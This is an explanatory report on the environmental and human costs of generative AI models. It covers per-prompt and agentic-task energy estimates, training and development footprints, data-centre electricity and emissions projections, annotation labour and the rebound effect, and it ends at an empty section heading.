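# The ethical costs of generative AI models: energy and water, labour, training data and synthetic content

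## What goes into a generative model, and who bears its costs?

Generative models are computer systems that learn patterns from very large collections of existing material and produce new text, images, audio, video or data records. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, image generators and coding assistants all run on them. Making and running a model takes electricity, water, metals, paid human labour and other people's writing and pictures, and some of the model's output ends up back on the public web. The developer pays the market price for part of this, and other people bear the remaining costs. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who neither chose the activity nor receive payment for it. The warming caused by generating a data centre's electricity is an externality, unlike the power bill, which is an ordinary business expense.

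Training is the computation that uses data to set a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request. The request is called a prompt and is usually typed text, which the software splits into tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. A language model builds its answer one token at a time by predicting which token is likely to come next, so a longer answer takes more computation and electricity.

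That electricity is measured in units ranging from the watt-hour (Wh) to the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a trillion times larger. A 10-watt LED bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), or 1,000 Wh, runs a dishwasher roughly once, and an average American home uses about 10,500 kWh a year. A gigawatt-hour (GWh), or a million kWh, would supply about 95 such homes for a year, and a terawatt-hour, or a billion kWh, would supply about 95,000. Researchers give emissions in tonnes of CO2e, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as all the greenhouse gases emitted. One passenger's return flight between San Francisco and New York emits about 1.2 tonnes of CO2e, according to Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*.

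### How a model gets made

Developers start by collecting material in bulk. For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic listed public web pages, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it had generated itself, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Storing such collections uses energy that the carbon accounts of models usually leave out. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, examined some 550,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing data and models. They estimated that the platform had used about 1 GWh for storage and that its users had used more than 2 TWh to keep their own copies. The figure for users assumes that one download in ten leads to three months of storage, so it could be much too high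 or too low. Wilson and colleagues also argue that platforms capture the value of the data while the people who supplied it get neither payment nor meaningful control.

A growing share of training data is synthetic, meaning that a model produced it instead of people writing it or recording it from observation. Wilson and colleagues note that synthetic data made up about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to train Microsoft's Phi-4. Training on synthetic data is not dishonest, but synthetic or invented data becomes fabricated data when somebody passes it off as real observation. For example, arithmetic exercises labelled as machine-written are synthetic, while machine-written answers to a survey that nobody took are fabricated if they are published as survey results.

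A model trained only on bulk text can continue a passage plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Most current chatbots are pretrained on large, diverse datasets and then given substantial post-training, which is how Anthropic describes the making of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. Much of post-training depends on annotation, the attaching of labels, ratings or corrections to data so that a model can learn from them. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) describes how finely this work is divided for speech systems, with some people paid to record their voices and others to transcribe the recordings and note the speaker's mood. Workers also check a finished model's answers and sometimes do the task themselves when the software can't. They bear the costs of this stage, often through low pay and exposure to graphic material, as Wilson and colleagues found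 among 134 data workers in Kenya.

Training runs on thousands of specialised chips at once, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). The electricity used is the number of chips multiplied by the power each draws and the hours they run, plus an allowance for cooling and other overheads. Apertus, for example, is an open Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the larger version takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At an assumed 560 watts each, that is roughly 5 GWh before any allowance for cooling.

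A calculation like this covers only the final run. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) calculated the energy used at every stage of developing Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, where two of the three work. The whole project used about 12.3 GWh.

| Part of the Olmo 3 project | CO2e (tonnes) | Water (thousand litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 | 2,512 |
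| Development: experiments, tuning, failed runs | 2,757 | 10,714 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 675 | 2,621 |
| Manufacturing the hardware (rough estimate) | 172 | 40 |
| Total | 4,251 | 15,887 |

Excluding data generation, development took 82% of the chip-hours, so a developer who reports only the final run understates the computing by a factor of about five. The Swiss project shows a similar pattern. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the logged runs that updated the earlier models used about 1.1 GWh, while the allocation for the whole project was about 5 GWh.

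Morrison and colleagues also found that post-training the larger Olmo model to follow instructions took 5,659 kWh in the final runs, about half a year's electricity for one American home. Post-training its "reasoning" version, which writes out long chains of working before it answers, took 17 times as much. Most of that energy went into generating practice answers, averaging over 10,000 tokens each, for an automatic checker to mark. Generating these answers is physically the same process as inference, so training and inference are less distinct for reasoning models than the definitions suggest.

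*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a taxonomy of seven life-cycle phases from making hardware to disposing of it, ranks manufacturing among the main sources of impact. Manufacturing's share of a model's emissions depends heavily on the local electricity. It is 4% for Olmo 3 in Texas, but *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) puts it at nearly half for Lucie, which was trained in France. The manufacturing estimates per chip-hour are close, at 13 grams of CO2e for Olmo and about 18 for Lucie. The difference in share comes from electricity, which adds about 435 grams per chip-hour for Olmo's final runs and about 18 for Lucie, though the two teams' methods also differ. All these manufacturing figures are uncertain because chipmakers do not publish the data.

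Once a model is public, inference begins, and every prompt adds to the total. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, wrote the relation as a formula:

Footprint = (training energy + number of queries × energy per query) × emissions per kWh

Patterson and colleagues cite industry estimates from 2019 that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning computing. If training takes 10 units of energy and inference takes 90, a redesign that doubles the training energy but cuts the inference energy by a fifth lowers the total from 100 to 92. Using more energy in training can therefore save energy overall, provided that people use the model enough.

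Outsiders can rarely check how a commercial model's footprint divides between development and use. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and 281,000 cubic metres of water for one model, Mistral Large 2, after 18 months of use. TechSpot reports that 85.5% of the emissions came from development and use together, a figure that does not separate the two. Mistral recommends tracking inference as a share of the total, but would make publishing that share optional.

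In the last stage, people post generated text and images online, where crawlers gather them to train the next model. Books written with AI assistance went from almost none of Amazon's new releases in 2022 to more than half in 2025, according to a study reviewed in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026). Readers spend time sorting through this material, and later developers face the risk of model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy in models trained on earlier models' output.

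### How the costs came to be discussed together

The energy question came first. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) trained several language models for up to a day each, measured the power they drew and scaled it up to the published training times. They multiplied the result by 1.58 to account for data-centre overheads, then by the American average of 0.954 pounds of CO2e per kWh. By this estimate, an ordinary training run of a translation model emitted 192 pounds of CO2e, while an automated search for a better model design emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel.

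The five-car figure became famous, usually as the emissions from training one model, a misreading that Tubaro repeated in 2025. It was an estimate for the search, and even for that it was far too high. Patterson and colleagues, who had access to Google's records, explained that the search had used a small stand-in task, while Strubell's team had reasonably assumed full-sized tasks. The estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation and 88 times too high for Google, whose search had emitted 3.2 tonnes. Emissions from training real models have since exceeded the mistaken estimate. Patterson and colleagues put the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020, at 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes.

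A less famous result from 2019 has held up better. Strubell and colleagues counted 4,789 training jobs over six months in the logs of one of their own projects. Training the resulting model once emitted 39 pounds, while all the tuning and experimentation emitted 78,468 pounds. The Olmo 3 accounts, which Strubell co-wrote, show the same pattern at a much larger scale. Olmo 3 also emitted roughly eight times as much as the institute's previous series. That increase fits poorly with a forecast by Google scientists, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), though one developer cannot refute a forecast about a whole field.

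In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) linked the energy use of language models to the other complaints and attributed them all to size. Larger models use more electricity, and they need more text than anyone can document or check, so prejudices in the text pass into the model unnoticed. The output reads as though a person meant it, when nobody did, and it can enter the training data of later models. The title refers to their description of a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". People still dispute that description, but the argument about costs does not depend on it. Bender and colleagues also asked whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, who are threatened by rising seas, to bear the environmental costs of English-language models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi,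 their language.

Tubaro focuses on paid annotators, whom that paper leaves out of its closing list of costs. The "dual footprint" of Tubaro's title is AI's pressure on nature and on labour, which Tubaro treats as products of a single global value chain. Argentina exports lithium, much of it to the United States, and its graduates label data for American platforms in the evenings to earn dollars. Madagascar exports nickel and cobalt to Japan and South Korea, and data work to French start-ups. In both countries, someone other than the buyer of the data work helps support the low-paid workers. Argentine data workers usually have a main job with a local employer, who provides their social protection. Many young workers in Madagascar's capital live with their parents because their wages do not cover rent. The parents' share of the cost is an externality, although the low wage itself, strictly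 speaking, is not, since the worker accepted it.

Tubaro offers this as a way of mapping costs, not measuring them. Two countries that export both minerals and data work are too few to show how common the pairing is. The cases also don't show how much of the mining is due to AI, since lithium, nickel and cobalt also go into car batteries. They do establish a mechanism: when a buyer is overseas and several contracts removed from its suppliers, the costs of cheap supply fall on people the buyer never deals with.

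### Three kinds of complaint

Objections to how generative models are built and used fall into three kinds, which need different evidence. The first is that people are harmed, as when a moderator develops trauma or a mine pollutes a village's water. A critic making this objection has to show an injury and its cause. The second is that something is taken without consent or fair return. A novelist whose book went into a training set can object even if it lost no sales, because the grievance is about permission and payment. The third is damage to a shared resource, such as the atmosphere, a river basin, the public web or the research record. Each contribution to that damage is tiny, so pointing out how little one prompt uses does not answer the objection, nor does an alarming global total show that any particular user did wrong.

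These costs also require different remedies. Doubling a moderator's wage addresses unfair pay, but the moderator still has to view graphic images. Switching to clean power reduces emissions without helping novelists whose work was used as training data.

There are also real benefits. Wilson and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about costs, credit large-scale data with better flood and wildfire warnings, advances in drug discovery and earlier detection of disease, though much of this comes from systems that predict or classify rather than generate content. They also acknowledge that data work brings income to places with few formal jobs. In research that Youngblood and colleagues review, the influx of AI-assisted books lowered average quality but increased by about 7% the estimated value readers got beyond what they paid.

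The harm done in developing a model does not by itself settle whether developing it was wrong. For example, the search behind the five cars emitted 3.2 tonnes, but Google then used the design it found to train a chatbot called Meena, which saved 48.5 tonnes, about fifteen times as much. That counts as a saving only if Google would have trained Meena anyway, and the training still emitted 96 tonnes. Even if the total benefits outweighed the harms, they would not answer Bender and colleagues' objection that the people who benefit from a model are often not the people it harms.

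## How much energy does one request use?

Published estimates for a short chatbot answer range from about 0.03 to 3.3 Wh. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 estimates of inference energy and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. The lowest figure for a short answer comes from a small open model and the highest from a 2023 calculation that relied on early guesses about ChatGPT's hardware. Five estimates for the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a similar large service, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Bahi settles on 0.34 Wh, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for two minutes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same number for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025, without explaining what it covered.

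### Google's measurement of Gemini

The most detailed figure from a commercial service is Google's. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, identified every model behind the Gemini app, including the small ones that route and rank prompts. They read the power drawn by the machines running those models, added the building's overhead and divided by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh:

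| Component | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips doing the work | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other building overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

What an estimate includes is called its measurement boundary. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a figure of 0.10 Wh with a narrower method, similar to earlier benchmarks, that counts only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Counting only those sites lowers the chips' energy use from 0.14 to 0.10 Wh, and leaving out the other equipment removes another 0.10 Wh. Someone comparing one company's narrow figure with another's broad one could therefore infer a twofold difference in efficiency where none existed. Of the 132 estimates in Bahi's database that give an energy value, only one fully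 counts idle machines.

Engineers express building overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity entering a data centre divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. Google's average is 1.09, so each kWh of computing needs another 0.09 kWh for cooling and other overhead. The best large data centres achieve about 1.1 to 1.2 and older or company-run ones 1.5 to 1.7, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Moving the same servers from a building with a PUE of 1.6 to one with 1.2 would save a quarter of the electricity.

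Google's figure is an unusual kind of median. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average and reported the value for the model that handled the middle prompt. Suppose 60 of every 100 prompts go to a small model averaging 0.2 Wh and 40 go to a large one averaging 2 Wh. This method would give 0.2 Wh, although the mean is 0.92 Wh. The researchers chose the median because a few very long prompts, or prompts sent to little-used models, can distort the mean. This is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying the result by the number of prompts does not give Google's total. The study also excludes image and video generation, training, users' devices and outside networks, and the researchers do not report how long the median prompt was.

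The same choice affects the study's claim that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold within a year. That would mean the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above the 2023 estimate that now looks too high for ChatGPT. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better models and some to keeping machines busier. But with this kind of median, sending most prompts to a smaller model can produce a large drop even if the bigger models have improved little.

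Elsworth and colleagues put the median prompt's emissions at 0.03 grams of CO2e and its water consumption at 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google metered the energy but calculated the carbon and water from company-wide averages. For carbon it used 94 grams per kWh, a "market-based" figure that credits Google for the clean electricity it buys under contract. The local grids supplying its data centres averaged 345 grams. Using that "location-based" figure would roughly triple the prompt's emissions, to about 0.09 grams. According to Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use*, the researchers Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao objected to the market-based figure and to the omission of water used by power stations. Both objections are fair, but neither changes the energy estimate of 0.24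 Wh.

### Requests that are not typical

A user who asks for a video or a long chain of reasoning can use hundreds of times as much energy as one who asks for a recipe. Bahi's reference values show the spread:

| Request | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
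| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

The values further down the table are much less certain than the first. Nine of the ten estimates for reasoning come from a single modelling study, the video figures come from open models, and those for agents come from two people's records of their own use. All of them exclude the energy used by idle machines and to manufacture hardware.

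Reasoning uses more energy mainly because the model writes more. According to IEA figures, one open model used 0.05 Wh per query with reasoning off and 7.6 Wh with it on, about 150 times as much, counting only the energy used by the chips. The increase can also be modest. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does the Energy Go?* that another model wrote 21% more tokens on a standard set of maths problems with reasoning on, and 75% more on harder competition problems. The energy per token changed by less than 1%.

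This variety matters when estimating an organisation's total electricity use. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled an Australian university with 20,000 students and found that the most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a "typical" figure by the number of prompts people type would understate the total by a factor of about 3.4 today, and by about 15 in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents. Part of the error comes from using a median instead of a mean, and the rest from model calls that software makes without the user seeing them.

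Even so, the modelled total for today is only 17.3 MWh a year, with a range of 3.1 to 47.1. The central estimate is less than two American homes use in a year. The 2030 scenario comes to 287 MWh. Garland and Heneghan had to assume the mix of tasks because nobody has measured it in enough detail, so the direction of the error is better established than its size.

### Why agentic tasks use so much more

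In an agentic task, a model works through many steps and tool calls instead of giving one answer. A coding agent told to fix a bug might search the files, read several of them, edit the code and run the tests, then try again if they fail. At each step the model receives the history of the task along with the newest result, so the text it processes keeps growing even when each reply is short.

Services limit this energy use by caching, or storing the results of processing earlier text so that the chips don't have to process it again. In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) examined how much energy caching saves. They derived a formula for the energy a request uses, fitted it to measurements of 13 open models, and applied it to the median request made by GitHub Copilot's coding agent. That request contains 68,000 tokens of input, 63,000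 of them cached, and produces 247 tokens of output.

For a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the formula gives 138 joules (one Wh is 3,600 joules) for a request containing only the 5,000 uncached tokens. Adding the other 63,000 tokens raises the energy to 1,788 joules without caching (13 times as much) and 669 joules with caching (4.8 times as much). Caching saves most of the work of reading the input, but the chip must still fetch the stored results for the entire history from memory each time it writes a new token. These predictions cover only the chip's energy for a single call to the model, and an agentic task involves many calls.

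Luo and colleagues measured the energy used for whole tasks. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on a server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. The model worked on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bugs in open-source software. One task took about 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh), which is about 35 minutes of running time at the server's average draw of 1,406 watts. The GPUs used 56% of the power, so measuring them alone would have given only about 460 Wh.

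The 830 Wh figure is high for the work done because the agent had the server to itself. Commercial services normally process many users' requests together, or in batches. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and with batching one reading serves several requests. When Luo and colleagues raised the load from 1 to 16 ordinary chat requests per second, the server produced nearly four times as many tokens while its power draw rose by only 16%.

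Per token of output, the lone agent used 63 times as much energy as the fully loaded server. Most of that gap seems to come from the lack of batching. Running maths problems one at a time on the same machine, with short inputs and no tools, used about 32 times as much energy per token as the loaded server. The agent's growing history and the pauses while tools ran would then account for roughly another doubling.

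At the loaded server's rate, the agent's output of about 51,000 tokens would have used 13 Wh. That is too low for a real agent, because the chat requests in that test did not carry a long history. A busy commercial service running this model would probably use between 13 and 830 Wh for the same task, although the largest commercial models are likely to need more energy per token.

The IEA's range for agentic use is lower, at 1.14 Wh without reasoning and 50 Wh with it. The IEA assumed a modest job of four to six model calls, counted only the energy used by GPUs and scaled up from benchmark results instead of measuring an agent's energy use. Bahi's 150 Wh comes from coding agents on commercial services, but the underlying analyses multiply token counts by assumed energy use per token. Much of the uncertainty is about the energy needed to read cached text, which no provider discloses. One of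 the two analysts tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy needed to read fresh text. For a substantial coding job on a commercial service, the most plausible range is tens to a few hundred Wh, though this could change once a provider publishes measurements.

### Energy per successful goal

An agent uses electricity whether or not it succeeds. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, therefore propose adding up the energy of every attempt, including the failures, and dividing by the number of goals achieved:

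Energy per successful goal = energy of all attempts ÷ number of goals with a correct result

In one run, a small model attempted a logic problem three times and produced an answer only on the third. The three attempts used 487 joules in total, but the average across the 21 model calls was only 23 joules, and the final attempt alone used 159. An agent can also finish a task without succeeding. Another model completed all 30 of its tool-use goals but passed none of the checks, so its energy per completed goal looked reasonable, while its energy per successful goal was undefined because there were no successes.

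An agent that uses ten times as much energy per goal as a single model call can use less energy per success only if the single call fails more than 90% of the time. Panigrahy and colleagues made 41 comparisons on goals that a single call could often achieve, such as factual questions and word problems. The agent used more energy per success in every one, from 1.84 to 51 times as much. The result reversed for an exact calculation that the single call usually got wrong. The agent passed the sum to a calculator and, with one model, used only 0.04 times as much energy per correct answer as the single call.

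These experiments used fairly small models and an agent that retried after errors but never checked its own answers. They also compared agents with single calls only on tasks that one written reply could complete. Fixing a bug in a large program usually requires reading files and running tests, so the results don't show that coding agents waste energy, but they do show why 830 Wh per task is an incomplete figure. If half of the attempted fixes worked, each working fix would have taken 1,660 Wh.

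### A day of chat against one agentic task

Take a person who asks a chatbot 20 short questions and 3 that need reasoning, using Bahi's reference values:

- 20 short answers × 0.34 Wh = 6.8 Wh
- 3 reasoning answers × 4.7 Wh = 14.1 Wh
- Total for the day = about 21 Wh

One task delegated to a coding agent, at 150 Wh, uses about as much energy as a week of such days. The low end of Bahi's range, 60 Wh, equals three days, and the 830 Wh that Luo and colleagues measured equals forty. Within each day, the three reasoning answers use twice as much energy as the twenty short ones combined. Asking fewer quick questions would therefore save little energy, and giving an agent fewer or shorter jobs would save much more.

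For scale, 150 Wh is about 15% of the energy used in a dishwasher cycle, which is small for one household. But agents can run all day without anyone watching, whereas having to read a chatbot's answers limits how many a person asks for.

### Training energy and who discloses it

Estimates of training energy also depend on what is included. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 2.79 million chip-hours for training its V3 model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the environmental costs of open models, assumes 350 watts per chip and 10% for overhead, which gives 1.07 GWh. Morrison and colleagues, who metered their own chips while training Olmo 3, multiply chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and then by a PUE of 1.2. Using those multipliers instead of the 10% nearly doubles the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.

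| Model | Energy (GWh) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 0.43 | Training, published estimate |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | Training, published estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.1–2.0 | Training, with assumed chip power |
| Olmo 3 | 1.9 | Final runs, calculated from their reported emissions |
| Olmo 3 | 12.3 | The whole project, including experiments |
| Apertus, larger version | 5 | Training, with assumed chip power and no cooling |

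GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the other models in the table are open ones that anyone can download. The table has no current model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic because developers of the leading models generally do not publish training energy, as *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* notes. The largest models may well take many times more energy to train than any listed here. Developers of open models often publish no figures either. *Position* found that only one of ten models it examined came with an energy figure and none came with a water figure.

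Disclosure about use is only slightly better. In the sources Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral publish per-query figures, and only Google explains how it measured the energy. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a sustainability report or detailed emissions figures by March 2026.

Mistral has gone furthest in life-cycle analysis, with a study of Mistral Large 2 that it prepared with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency. The model's total emissions in the study include its use, although PC Gamer attributed them to training alone. The study puts a 400-token reply at 1.14 grams of CO2e and 45 millilitres of water. The carbon figure is 38 times Google's. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model, the electricity supply or what each estimate includes, because Mistral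 does not disclose the energy use behind its figure.

### Why inference now outweighs training

A developer trains a model once, but users run it for as long as it stays in service. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite an estimate that inference, or running the model, accounts for up to 90% of its life-cycle energy, which is close to industry estimates from 2019. No leading developer publishes how its energy use divides between training and inference, so the claim rests on such estimates and on arithmetic.

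Inference can use more energy than development for a popular model, but for the biggest models this depends heavily on long requests. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024. At 0.34 Wh each, answering them would use as much electricity in 36 days as the whole Olmo 3 project. If a leading commercial model took a hundred times as much energy to develop as Olmo 3, short answers at the same rate would take ten years to match that energy, far longer than most models stay in use. Agents would match it within a year with only about 22 million tasks a day, at 150 Wh each.

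More efficient models and chips reduce the energy used per request. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Developers have used part of that gain for longer reasoning and for agents, and more people are using the models. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) notes that Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, even as the company reported large gains in computing per unit of electricity.

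## How much electricity and carbon does it add up to?

The world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That is as much as 46 million average American homes use in a year, and about 1.5% of world demand. Generative AI accounts for only part of this total, which also includes streaming films, running online shops and storing company files. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

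### Where the totals come from

No agency meters all the world's data centres, so analysts generally estimate their electricity use from the number of servers installed, the power each type draws and the overhead of the buildings. Estimates for the same year therefore differ. The market research firm Gartner (2025) put the 2025 total at 448 TWh, 37 TWh below the IEA's figure. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a report from a United Nations University institute, also gives 448 TWh for 2025, and 945 TWh for 2030. Its 2025 figure matches Gartner's and its 2030 figure comes from a 2025 IEA report, so it does not independently confirm either.

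| Estimate | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | 485 | 950 |
| Gartner, November 2025 | 448 | 980 |
| Aczel and colleagues, June 2026 | 448 | 945 |

Data centres' electricity demand grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand from AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. It projects that all data centres will use 950 TWh that year, about 3% of world demand and slightly more than Japan uses today. Shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections make much faster growth unlikely in the next few years, though the IEA says demand could be higher after 2030. Gartner (2026) expects data-centre demand to rise by 26% in 2026, to 565 TWh.

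Aczel and colleagues, citing Gartner, attribute about 93 TWh of the 2025 total to AI, or roughly a fifth. If that share rises to 40% by 2030, as some projections suggest, AI would use 378 TWh. Ordinary computing would also grow, from about 355 to 567 TWh, so AI would account for a little over half of the increase. Gartner more recently estimated that AI-optimised servers will use 31% of the total in 2026, or about 175 TWh, and overtake conventional servers in 2027.

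In their AI figures, the IEA counts buildings designed for AI, while Gartner counts specialised machines, wherever they are. Both categories include non-generative AI, such as systems that rank search results or recommend products, so 93 TWh is probably too high an estimate for generative models.

### From electricity to emissions

Aczel and colleagues calculate emissions by multiplying electricity use by the world-average emissions per kWh. They get 189 million tonnes of CO2e for 2025, less than half a per cent of global emissions, and 399 million for 2030. The IEA projects about 350 million tonnes in 2035, double the present level and about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. This is lower than Aczel and colleagues' figure for 2030, although data centres will probably be using more electricity by 2035.

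The main reason is that the two calculations treat the electricity supply differently. Dividing the UN emissions by the UN electricity totals gives 422 grams per kWh in both years, so the UN calculation assumes that power generation gets no cleaner. Dividing the IEA's 350 million tonnes for 2035 by the 950 TWh projected for 2030 gives 368 grams, and the true figure must be lower if demand keeps growing after 2030. Coal supplied about 30% of data centres' power in 2025, and the IEA expected renewables and gas to increase their shares, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Even so, the IEA's emissions projection for 2035 is up from 300 million tonnes a year earlier.

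The IEA's approach suits a forecast better, and the UN figure for 2030 is best read as an estimate of what the projected demand would emit on today's grids. A world average also ignores where data centres are. Nearly half are in the United States, where electricity emits 18% less carbon per unit than the world average. Electricity in India emits 51% more than the average, and in France, Sweden and Switzerland about 90% less.

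However, an average can understate the emissions that new demand causes. When a data centre opens, the extra power comes from plants that can raise their output or that would otherwise have closed. Aczel and colleagues give the example of the coal-fired Clover Power Station in Virginia, whose owners have postponed its retirement until 2045 as demand from data centres grows.

The UN report also estimates land use, counting power plants, reservoirs and fuel extraction. Generating electricity for data centres took up about 6,900 square kilometres in 2025 and would take up more than 14,500 in 2030. Cutting carbon can increase land use. Replacing coal with bioenergy lowers emissions by 72% on average but needs a hundred times as much land, because the fuel has to be grown. Brazil's hydropower-heavy grid emits 77% less carbon per kWh than the world average but uses nearly three times as much land.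 The land totals are harder to interpret than the carbon totals, because a square kilometre of flooded valley counts the same as a square kilometre of farmland with wind turbines on it.

### Why chat prompts explain so little

Aczel and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's prompts use 383 GWh a year, taking 0.42 Wh for each, which is within the range of the measurements described earlier. The number of prompts follows from simple division:

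- 383 GWh a year ÷ 365 days = 1.05 GWh a day
- 1.05 GWh ÷ 0.42 Wh = 2.5 billion prompts a day

The 383 GWh used by these prompts is 0.09% of the electricity that data centres used in 2025 and about 0.4% of the part attributed to AI. If the average prompt used ten times as much energy, the total would still be below 1% of data-centre electricity. A person who sends 20 prompts a day at 0.42 Wh uses about 3 kWh a year, enough for three dishwasher cycles.

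Other familiar uses do not close the gap:

| Use | Assumed volume | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT text prompts | 2.5 billion a day | 0.4 |
| AI images | 300 million a day | 0.3 |
| AI video clips | 25 million a day, a fifth of them complex | 1.4 |
| An AI answer to every internet search | All conventional searches | Under 4 |

The first three rows come from Aczel and colleagues, who assumed the volumes of images and videos. The last row comes from the IEA. Aczel and colleagues' estimate for AI search is much higher, at 15 TWh, because they assumed 3 Wh for each of 5 trillion searches. Using their own figure for a ChatGPT prompt instead would give 2.1 TWh.

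Together the four rows come to about 6 TWh, or less than 7% of the 93 TWh attributed to AI. Training well-known models does not account for most of the remaining electricity. The UN report puts GPT-4's training at 50 to 70 GWh, so a hundred such runs would use 5 to 7 TWh. The rest must include coding agents, requests that business software sends automatically, experiments, recommendation systems and idle machines, but companies do not publish a breakdown.

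Asking chatbots for shorter answers would save little electricity. Aczel and colleagues calculate that a "concise mode" that cut the energy of each ChatGPT prompt by a quarter would save 87 to 98 GWh a year, about 0.02% of the electricity data centres use.

### Does efficiency raise total use?

Better chips and software reduce the energy each task needs, but they also make the task cheaper, so people may do more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the extra use outweighs the saving, total energy consumption rises. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that using coal more efficiently had not reduced England's coal consumption.

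Suppose the energy used per task halves. If people then do 50% more tasks, total energy use falls to 75% of what it was. If they do three times as many, it rises to 150%. People disagree about which case is closer to the truth for AI, and about how much of the extra use is due to greater efficiency.

The recent figures look like a strong rebound. Energy per task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. The main providers reported three times as many active users, according to the IEA. If each user had kept making the same requests, the energy used to answer them would have fallen by about 70%. Heavier work, including reasoning, agents, video and the training of new models, must have more than offset that fall. Scarce capacity has a similar effect, because an operator with a queue of customers can give any chip time it saves to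 the next customer, and the chip keeps drawing power.

But efficiency and total energy use can rise together without one causing the other. Models also became more capable, and five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, a sum the IEA expects to grow by another 75% in 2026. Much of the growth might have happened even with less efficient chips. If so, efficiency has kept total energy use lower than it would otherwise have been. Nobody has measured how much people would have used AI if each use still took as much energy as before, which we would need to know to test the Jevons paradox.

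Kaveh Madani, who directs the UN institute, says in UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) that growing use makes AI's footprint "far bigger than what we save through efficiency gains". The evidence supports only the weaker claim that efficiency gains have not stopped total electricity use from rising. Aczel and colleagues propose limits on the tokens, chip-hours or kilowatt-hours that organisations use. Limits on electricity would hold down the total whatever drives the growth, but they would also block some valuable uses.

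### Gas turbines in Southaven

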